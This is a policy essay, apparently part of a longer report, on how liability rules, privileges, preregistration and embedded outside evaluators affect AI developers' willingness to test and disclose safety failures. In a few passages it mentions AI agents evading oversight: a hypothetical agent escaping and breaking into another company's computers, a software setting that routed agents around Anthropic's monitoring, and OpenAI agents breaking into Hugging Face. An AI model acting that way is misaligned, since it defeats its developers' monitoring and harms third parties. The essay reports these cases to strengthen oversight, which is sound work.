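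A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has almost as much reason to word a confidential filing cautiously as a public one. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed stronger protection through a safe harbour from liability arising from participation in its reporting scheme. Kolt and colleagues worried that disclosure could increase developers' liability, and that a duty to disclose test results could deter rigorous testing. Under their scheme, the government would receive the full report. Independent experts, and other developers that contributed reports of their own, would get a version without commercial secrets and, where necessary, without the company's name.

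Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from such a safe harbour. They also left open its most important term, which is whether it would bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence or excuse the developer from paying for the harm that the report describes. Injured people would lose far more under the second option.

The public learns little from the confidential filings. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. Both will contain anonymous totals, though even totals may be hard to anonymise with so few large developers.

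Many alarming events will not appear in the totals. If an agent escaped and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic damage, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around its controls and its behaviour showed that catastrophic risk was materially higher.

Confidential reporting also relies on officials to act on a known hazard, and they may not. The FDA, for example, had GlaxoSmithKline's own estimate of Avandia's heart risk before outsiders published theirs. A regulator can do more than the public about some AI risks, such as a model's ability to help build weapons, but users themselves need to be warned if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

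### Model reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

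A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a model report, normally before release, with its risk analysis, test results and reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It has to publish a summary only if that is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. EU officials must protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

It is less clear whether injured people can obtain these reports. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) observes that the AI Act gives access to officials but not to claimants. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume a breach of the duty of care if a company refused. The EU dropped the proposal in 2025.

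The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly fills the gap. It covers products, including software, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. A judge could probably order a developer to produce a model report under this rule, but no court has had the chance to decide.

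### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts may phone the sender for details before removing names and other identifying facts. They return a dated strip to the sender as proof of filing and add many of the reports to a public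 database.

FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports for enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not reveal a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

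People have sent well over a million reports to NASA's confidential aviation safety reporting system, so they are willing to use a protected channel. There is no good estimate of how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports can't show how often an error occurs. If AI developers adopted a similar system, their engineers could learn what had gone wrong at other companies, but the public would still have no failure rates.

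The NASA system protects individuals, whereas the defendant in most AI cases is a company. Airlines run other programmes, in which employees report problems to the airline and the FAA, and Congress limits what the FAA may release from them. But a regulator's promise of confidentiality doesn't settle whether crash victims can obtain the reports in court, and judges have disagreed about this. A federal judge in Florida recognised a limited privilege for the reports after a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, while another federal judge refused to after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky.

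### The patient safety privilege

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is closer to what a cautious AI developer might want. Congress wanted hospitals to study their errors and pool what they learned without creating evidence for malpractice suits. If a hospital prepares an analysis for a patient safety organisation, a body listed by the federal health department, the analysis is privileged. With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain it in discovery or use it in a civil, criminal or administrative case. The department can fine people who disclose it improperly.

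The privilege doesn't cover medical records, bills or anything else the hospital keeps for another purpose. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose, the patient can still get the chart and question the nurse under oath, but can't get the hospital's study of why it happened.

Patients and hospitals have disputed whether the federal privilege covers documents that hospitals also keep to comply with state law. In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court decided that a hospital could not use the privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. A similar privilege for AI would immediately raise the same question, because California and New York already require developers to assess catastrophic risks and report incidents.

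The evidence that the act has made patients safer is weak. In 2019, the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that 80% of those said its feedback had helped to prevent harm. The second figure reflects the hospitals' own opinion, and the inspector general did not compare them with similar hospitals outside the system. The inspector general also found that hospitals were still uncertain about the legal protections more than a decade after the act passed.

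An injured patient may lose the best evidence that a hospital ignored a pattern of harm. The hospital's own study of 30 overdoses, for example, would prove that it knew it had a problem, while the patient's chart can prove only one overdose. The patient would struggle to reconstruct that study without access to other people's records.

AI developers have no equivalent statute, and US courts seldom create a general privilege for self-criticism. In 1992, the federal appeals court for California and other western states refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews from disclosure, saying that companies already have good reasons to carry them out. AI developers have many of the same reasons, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits.

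### What happened when states protected environmental audits

State environmental audit laws offer a better test of whether protection changes behaviour. Oregon passed the first in 1993, and more than 20 states followed. Some laws made a company's internal environmental audit privileged, some waived penalties for companies that reported and corrected their own violations, and several did both.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws, partly because secrecy would make pollution rules harder to enforce, and adopted a narrower policy. Suppose a factory saved $100,000 by delaying a repair and would normally owe that amount plus a $400,000 penalty for the seriousness of the violation. If the factory finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and meets the other conditions, the EPA will waive the $400,000 but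 can still demand the $100,000. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious harm, and it leaves the audit open to discovery.

A 2008 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations under the EPA's policy if inspectors or prosecutors had recently taken an interest in them, and if they had immunity for what they reported. Leniency therefore seems to work best when a company also fears that officials will find the problem anyway. This is a problem for AI safety, because regulators can't inspect a model's undisclosed test results as easily as they can measure smoke from a chimney.

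The evidence on compliance is mixed. In 2011, Toffel and Short reported that companies that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later complied better, but companies that volunteer may already have been planning to improve. The same year, a study of Michigan factories by Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules. A 1998 evaluation by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that the state laws led more facilities to audit or disclose.

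These studies support reducing penalties more strongly than they support keeping audits secret. California could lower the SB 53 penalty for a developer that promptly reports its own violation without taking any evidence away from injured people.

### Does the rule on later repairs cover a new test?

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses a worry companies sometimes have, that fixing a product will look like an admission that the old version was dangerous. Suppose a chatbot's advice injures a user in May, and in August its developer adds a filter for long conversations. In federal court, the user can't use the filter as evidence that the developer was careless or that the old product was defective. He may be able to use it for another purpose, such as proving that a filter was feasible if the developer disputes that.

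Now suppose that in July the developer had run the old model through 200 long conversations, found 14 failures and built the filter in response. Rule 407 covers measures that would have made the earlier injury less likely. The filter would have done that, but the test alone would not, so the user could probably show the jury the 14 failures.

Federal courts have often reasoned this way. In a 1986 case about a helicopter crash, the Tenth Circuit allowed evidence of a stress test that the manufacturer ran on a part after the accident. But in the same year, the Ninth Circuit treated a police department's internal investigation of a death as a remedial measure and upheld its exclusion from evidence. A developer could cite the second case to argue that its new test was an inseparable part of the repair.

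The rule also applies only to measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury, so it would not cover OpenAI's October 2025 changes to ChatGPT in a suit over an injury that November. It restricts what jurors may hear but does not stop plaintiffs from obtaining documents in discovery.

Many of the ChatGPT suits are in California's state courts, which have a similar rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court decided that this rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products, the kind the Raines are bringing. It reasoned that a mass producer would not delay a safety improvement, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep evidence from one plaintiff. That reasoning is persuasive for a developer with hundreds of millions of users, but less so when the developer is deciding whether to test a model it has already replaced, since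 skipping that test would not expose anyone to a new danger.

Lawmakers could extend the rule to new tests of old models, which would give developers less reason to stop publishing older models' scores beside those of new ones. But if the Raines had been unable to use GPT-4o's 73.5% score, they would have lost one of the few public measurements of how that model behaved in longer conversations.

### The RISE Act's exchange of documentation for immunity

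The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, would give developers immunity in exchange for publishing information. The immunity would cover errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client.

To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both up to date. The specification includes the system prompt, the guiding documents used in training and the instructions given to human raters. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failures.

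Suppose a doctor asks an AI product whether two drugs are safe together, and it misses a dangerous interaction. Under the bill, the injured patient could sue the doctor, but could sue the developer only for recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The bill would not affect the Raines' claims, since their son was not a professional's client. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI".

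The immunity is still broad where it applies. The bill defines errors to include false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so developers would escape liability for ordinary carelessness.

The bill also lets developers choose their metrics. A model card must describe the product's evaluation methods and performance at least as rigorously as industry peers do. If every company published an easy test of drug interactions, that might be enough to earn immunity. The statute could also create a precedent effect, since other companies might have to match the first one to publish a harder test, which would give each developer a reason to hope that none did.

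Developers would have 30 days to update the documents after discovering a new and material failure. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity if the delay caused a later injury. This gives developers a good incentive to publish known failures, but the 30 days begin only when the developer discovers the failure. A developer that avoided a test would have nothing to add to its model card, and a plaintiff would have to show that ignoring the danger was reckless.

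AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction on 12 June 2025. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 originally offered developers more legal protection. Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certification as a defence against liability, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Developers would have had to tell the certifier about the risks and incidents they found.

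The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out objections to such immunity: a company that can't be sued has less reason to be careful, and people who did nothing wrong must bear the cost of their injuries. The committee was also uneasy that certifiers would audit their own independence. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. The bill's opponents included both the California Chamber of Commerce and a group of plaintiffs' lawyers.

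The bill's supporters then weakened the protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a digest of a later version in which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have protected developers much less than a complete defence, because a plaintiff who alleges negligence already has to prove it, and reasonable care does not defeat every claim that a product was defective.

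By July 2026, the bill had become a plan for setting audit standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a clause under which nobody would be liable solely for failing to meet one of the standards. That clause would have limited the precedent effect, since a new standard would not automatically have become a legal duty. A plaintiff could still have cited the standard as evidence of what a careful developer does.

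SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to begin selecting and regulating independent verification organisations by January 2028. The digest of the final version mentions neither immunity nor a presumption of care, so a developer that invites verification will apparently get no special protection in court.

Recent proposals in Congress have not followed the RISE Act either. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability didn't depend on carelessness, claimants would have less need to prove what a developer knew, and keeping a bad test result on file would carry less legal risk. The RISE Act would also reduce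 that risk, but by leaving the injured client without a claim against the developer.

### Does good documentation already lower liability?

Kierans and colleagues argue that candid records help the company that keeps them, because a developer that can prove it followed a recognised framework should be easier to defend in a negligence case. All these protections are based on the assumption that such records hurt the company. If Kierans and colleagues are right, developers need better records more than they need new privileges.

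The evidence here comes mainly from other industries. Research on nuclear security involving judges, lawyers and insurers reportedly confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and help it get insurance. Strict documentation rules are also said to have helped aviation software by making legal responsibility more predictable.

This is informed opinion about how courts and insurers behave, and it does not measure what happened to companies that kept better records. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect because US law caps the industry's liability for accidents. An operator with capped liability risks less by being candid than an AI developer with no cap.

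The argument is strongest for a developer that finds a fault and fixes it, and weakest for one that releases the product anyway. Kierans and colleagues write that a company without a plan to halt an unacceptably risky system would breach its duty of care, and that courts would probably consider practices revealed by subpoena. Their claim therefore gives careful developers a reason to document more. But the developers most likely to want a privilege are those that don't know how to fix what they have found, and the claim gives them little reassurance.

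### A protected result and an unprotected lie

Suppose Congress creates a privilege for AI developers modelled on the patient safety act. A company runs its chatbot through 500 simulated conversations about medicines and finds that it recommends a dangerous dose in 60 of them (12%). The company sends this analysis to an approved safety organisation but still claims on its website that the chatbot gives safe dosing advice in 99% of conversations. A man follows the chatbot's advice, is badly injured and sues.

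| Evidence | Can he use it? |
|---|---|
| The analysis, including the 12% | No |
| Staff messages written to prepare the analysis | No |
| His own conversation with the chatbot | Yes |
| 35 earlier complaints to customer service | Yes; the company kept them for another purpose |
| Records of which safeguards were running | Yes |
| The model | Yes, if the court orders access for his expert |
| The claim on the website | Yes |

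His expert runs 500 new conversations and counts 55 dangerous answers, or 11%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. A 1% failure rate would have produced about five. The result is strong evidence that the product was dangerous and that the 99% claim was false. Privilege protects the company's own test results, but anyone with access to the model can measure the failure rate again.

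The man can't easily prove that the company knew, because 35 complaints among millions of users may not look like much of a warning. Without the analysis, he may lose his claim for punitive damages, and fraud would be even harder to prove. The privilege would then protect a company that told its users something different from what it told its safety organisation.

Congress could prevent this with an exception. If the man produced good evidence that a public statement was false, a judge could read the analysis in private and release it if it contradicted the statement. The patient safety act has a similar procedure, but only for criminal cases. A developer that published the 12%, or made no claim about dosing, would keep full protection.

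The privilege would also have to require the company to preserve the tested model, its system prompt and its safeguards, because developers retire models quickly and a claimant's expert can't test one that no longer exists. Letting every claimant's expert repeat the company's tests would be reckless if the model might help someone build a biological weapon, so in those cases the court would have to appoint a tester that could do the work securely.

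## Fixing the metric in advance and using outside evaluators

Privileges and safe harbours reduce the legal risk of admitting a bad safety result. Lawmakers and companies could instead leave developers fewer ways to avoid producing one. A developer could commit to a test before running it, use the same test as its competitors, or let outsiders choose the test and write the report.

### What a developer would register

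An AI developer could file a dated plan before it tests a model, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. The sample entry below is for the successor to Model 4, the fictional chatbot that gave harmful help with secretly tracking a partner in 12% of test conversations.

| Field | Entry for Model 5 |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model help someone secretly track a partner? |
| Version | The exact release candidate, with safeguards on and then off |
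| Cases | 600 scenarios of 20 turns, which the registry draws from a sealed pool of 3,000 |
| Main metric | Share of conversations, safeguards on, that contain any harmful help |
| Scoring | Two graders follow a lodged guide without knowing which model replied; a third settles disagreements |
| Comparison | Model 4 on the same scenarios |
| Threshold | No release if more than 60 conversations (10%) fail |
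| Runs | One; the developer must report any repeat |
| Publication | Within 30 days of release, or of a decision not to release |

The threshold needs some thought because a model that truly fails 10% of the time would pass this test about half the time. If the limit were 47 failures instead of 60, the same model would pass only about 5% of the time.

Suppose staff realise halfway through that the scoring guide treats advice on finding a lost phone as harmful. They can correct the guide, but the registry keeps the original and records the date, the reason and whether anyone had seen results. The developer reports the number of failures under both versions. If 66 conversations fail under the old guide (11%) and 54 under the new one (9%), readers can see that the model passed only because of the correction.

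Gringras (2026) had to make a larger correction in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Gringras registered a study of six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through "scaffolds", software that splits up a task or lets a model use tools. The questions registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to measure factual recall. Gringras filed an addendum with a proper sycophancy test and reported the original questions separately, as a comparison with no safety content. Gringras labelled a later experiment, prompted by the first results, as exploratory.

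The study also shows why a plan should include the scoring rule. If Gringras had counted refusals with a keyword search instead of an AI judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated.

### Who would hold the plan

A public registry would work for most plans. Gringras used the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers register study plans. But publishing the prompts for a biological weapons test could help attackers, and developers could train their models on those prompts.

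For such a test, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the file of prompts, which is a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the prompts. If the file is short, the developer should add random characters before computing the hash, or outsiders could guess the contents and check their guesses. The developer could give the file to a government body such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or to an outside evaluator, and the recipient would later confirm that it matched the published code.

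A hash proves only that a file existed on a certain date. A developer could register ten sealed plans, each with a different threshold, and later reveal only one whose threshold its model had met. The registry would therefore have to number each company's entries and publish a list of those without results.

It is harder to stop a developer from testing privately before it registers a plan. A medical trial can take years, but a company can run a chatbot test in an afternoon and then register a test it knows the model will pass. The sample entry guards against this by letting the registry choose the test cases.

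Another safeguard is to register the plan before the model exists. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered their protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released afterwards. They also registered a rule for which future models would qualify, and only the first qualifying model counted as the confirmatory test. A developer could similarly register the tests for its next model on the day it releases the current one.

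*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its full specification before collecting data, and its software stopped if a company's service returned a model version other than the one specified.

Gringras calls registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but there are proposals to change this. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) includes a registered protocol for judging "gates", checks that a system must pass before deployment. The protocol measures how often a gate blocks a safe system and how often it lets a risky one through. Reuel and colleagues' reporting template includes a question about whether a public, dated plan came before the evaluation was built.

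No AI developer appears to have publicly registered a full plan for its pre-release safety tests, so the effect of registration on testing is unknown. Registration would make it harder to switch metrics after a bad result, but developers could still leave awkward questions out of the plan. A registered plan would also give plaintiffs a dated record of every missed threshold, and a company could avoid that by registering only tests it expected to pass. Testers also need freedom to look for failures that nobody predicted, and they could report that work separately, marked as unplanned.

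### How a common test protects a candid developer

If one developer publishes a 12% failure rate and its competitors publish nothing, it looks worse than they do. If the competitors have to run the same test and get 10% and 15%, its result is in the middle. The developer then has less to lose by being candid, and it can no longer pick a flattering comparison.

In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report scores on a few shared benchmarks of AI research and software engineering for each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The schedule would stop a company from waiting until it had a model that scored well. However, these benchmarks measure capability rather than safety, and the strongest models may be nearing the maximum scores, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge.

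Developers would also have to run the test the same way. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended answers changed safety scores by about 5–20 percentage points on otherwise identical questions. Part of the gap probably comes from scoring, since software extracted the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the others. Two companies could honestly report results on the same benchmark that aren't comparable.

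A single overall safety score would hide even more. One scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Developers can also game a common test by training on its questions. The organiser can check for this by keeping some questions secret. If a model fails 2% of the public questions and 12% of equally hard secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public questions or very similar ones.

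### California's self-driving disengagement reports

California's rules for self-driving cars show how a common metric can fail. Since 2014, companies testing these cars on public roads have had to report their "disengagements" every year. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off because the technology detects a failure, or when the test driver must take over immediately for safety. A 2018 revision extended the definition to cars without a driver on board. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

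Companies had to decide for themselves when safety required a takeover. For its first report, Google replayed its drivers' takeovers in a simulator and left out those in which the car would have driven safely on its own. It reported 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. Drivers had taken over for safety in 69 of them, and the simulations suggested that 13 of those 69 would have ended in contact with another object.

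Apple's 2018 report listed about 69,500 disengagements in 79,700 miles, which put it near the bottom of the rankings. In July it switched from a broader definition to counting only "important" disengagements, such as those that could have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. Its recorded rate fell from roughly three per mile to one every 2,000 miles. Apple ranked so low largely because it had used the broader definition for half the year. A common metric might have protected companies that reported candidly, but here it made one look worse for doing so.

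Tesla has avoided most of this reporting by classifying its software as driver assistance rather than autonomous technology, so it doesn't have to report when customers take over from the software.

Small samples also made comparisons unreliable. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, went from one disengagement per 206 miles in 2018 to one per 18,050 miles in 2019, ahead of Waymo (Google's former self-driving project) at about one per 13,200. Baidu's 2019 figure was based on six disengagements in 108,300 miles. With so few events, its underlying rate could have been anywhere from one per 8,000 miles to one per 49,000, so the ranking did not establish that its cars were better.

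Critics included companies that did well in the rankings. Kyle Vogt of Cruise argued in 2020 that disengagements reveal little about whether a car is ready for commercial use, partly because a quiet suburb is much easier to drive in than central San Francisco. Companies can also test in other states, where California's rule doesn't apply. Researchers led by Francesca Favarò found in 2018 that manufacturers had interpreted the reporting requirement differently.

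The most serious objection is that the metric can make testing more dangerous. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that a company trying to lower its count of driver takeovers may discourage drivers from taking over when they should. An AI developer that had to publish how often its staff halted an autonomous agent would have the same incentive to discourage necessary halts.

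In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on events such as system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking. A car's own records can more often confirm these events, so fewer reports would depend on someone's judgment of whether a driver needed to take over. The best common metrics for AI would probably also count events that an outsider can check in a log.

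### What outside evaluators may publish

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) compares four ways to disclose the findings.

| Disclosure | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
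| A statement | Who reviewed the company, why and when | Readers may mistake a review for a pass |
| A summary | Scope, access, main findings, limits and recommendations | Readers can't check the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, evidence and unresolved questions | More risk of exposing secrets, and more work |

They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

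They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that the review had taken place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use the clause after a damaging review. Readers who knew about the clause could reasonably treat a statement that only confirmed the review as bad news, much as Grossman's buyers treat a seller's silence.

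### METR's reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Changing one software setting mislabeled an agent's activity and routed it around the monitoring. Another bug had left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than a day after METR identified it. Tests of a finished model, like those reported in system cards, would probably have missed both problems.

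In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information. METR says it later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

The terms of METR's reviews have varied. Four companies gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without requiring the right to approve the text. In the report, which also drew on the Anthropic pilot, METR concluded that the agents that companies were using internally plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. However, Charnock and colleagues note that the report doesn't mark each place where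 METR removed supporting context.

Anthropic had more say over METR's summary in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card. METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR says it did not set out to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so a reader shouldn't treat the summary as an audit. METR (2026) accepted the same editing terms for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR was not paid for either review, which removes one incentive to please the company, though an evaluator may still want to be invited back.

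The redactions were heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

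### Who chooses the evaluator and edits the report

The developer usually chooses its evaluator and can choose when to invite one. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may be more willing to commission a one-off review when it expects a good result.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, including time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but for other findings it mainly lets the company announce the problem and the solution together.

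OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Two of them have disclosed terms that leave OpenAI considerable control.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, participating staff and any request for more access need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will not be paid. It can reveal which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

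Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the limits on its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

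Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from AI safety researchers. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Contact between staff and evaluators had already caused a dispute. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem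 was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job.

The public record doesn't establish which account is right. Either way, employees may become more guarded with evaluators unless the company tells them in writing what they may share.

### Who bears the legal risk

An outside review can create evidence against the developer that invited it. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. Charnock and colleagues cite this case and warn that voluntary reviews may expose well-intentioned companies to legal risks that other companies avoid by refusing review.

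Evaluators also worry that a developer could sue them for going beyond the agreed scope, or that they could receive a subpoena for their notes. Charnock and colleagues propose a contract in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith testing. Injured users could still sue the developer, and a confidentiality agreement would not ordinarily override a court order. The contract can require the evaluator to tell the developer about a subpoena, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment.

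### The January 2026 auditing proposal

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics instead of checking the ones a company has picked. Audits would cover the whole organisation and four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as self-harm. Auditors would state the assumptions behind every conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true.

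One proposal defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the first level, which is the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends that leading developers aim in the near term for the second level, where auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but audits at the third and fourth levels are not yet technically possible.

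To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a separate body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These rules matter more when audits are compulsory. Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but developers can still look for a lenient one.

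### Comparing the designs

The ratings below are judgments, since nobody has compared these designs on AI developers.

| Design | Less selection | More testing | Useful public information | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary registration | Strong once the plan is lodged, weak before | Little effect; may discourage risky tests | Strong | Weak if the developer can test privately first |
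| Compulsory common test | Strong for that test | Guarantees one test but may crowd out others | Strong for comparisons | Weak without secret cases and a tight definition |
| Voluntary embedded assessment | Moderate; the developer picks the evaluator and the time | Strong where evaluators have access | Anything from a sentence to a full report | Moderate |
| Compulsory audit with the auditor's metrics | Strong | Strong | Moderate; much stays confidential | Strong if the developer can't shop for an auditor |

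I would combine a small set of common tests with an outside evaluator who holds secret test cases and registers the evaluation plan in advance. The secret cases would make it hard for developers to rehearse the test, and the registered plan would limit the evaluator's freedom to soften the result. Embedded assessors could then look for dangers that the common tests missed.

Registration would work well with a narrow legal protection. For example, a statute could establish that missing a registered threshold is not in itself proof of negligence, while still letting injured people use the result as evidence. Regulators could also reduce penalties for a developer that published the failure promptly and fixed it. Without protection like this, a cautious company would do better to register a loose threshold or none.

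A common test could also improve the RISE Act. Under the Act, a whole industry might earn immunity with an easy test. Congress could instead require a test with cases chosen by an independent evaluator.

Privilege fits exploratory work best, because testers looking for unknown failures need to write down their suspicions freely. It is a poor fit for an embedded assessment that ends in a bare statement, because the developer could then advertise that independent experts had reviewed its model, while neither the public nor an injured user could find out what the experts had concluded.
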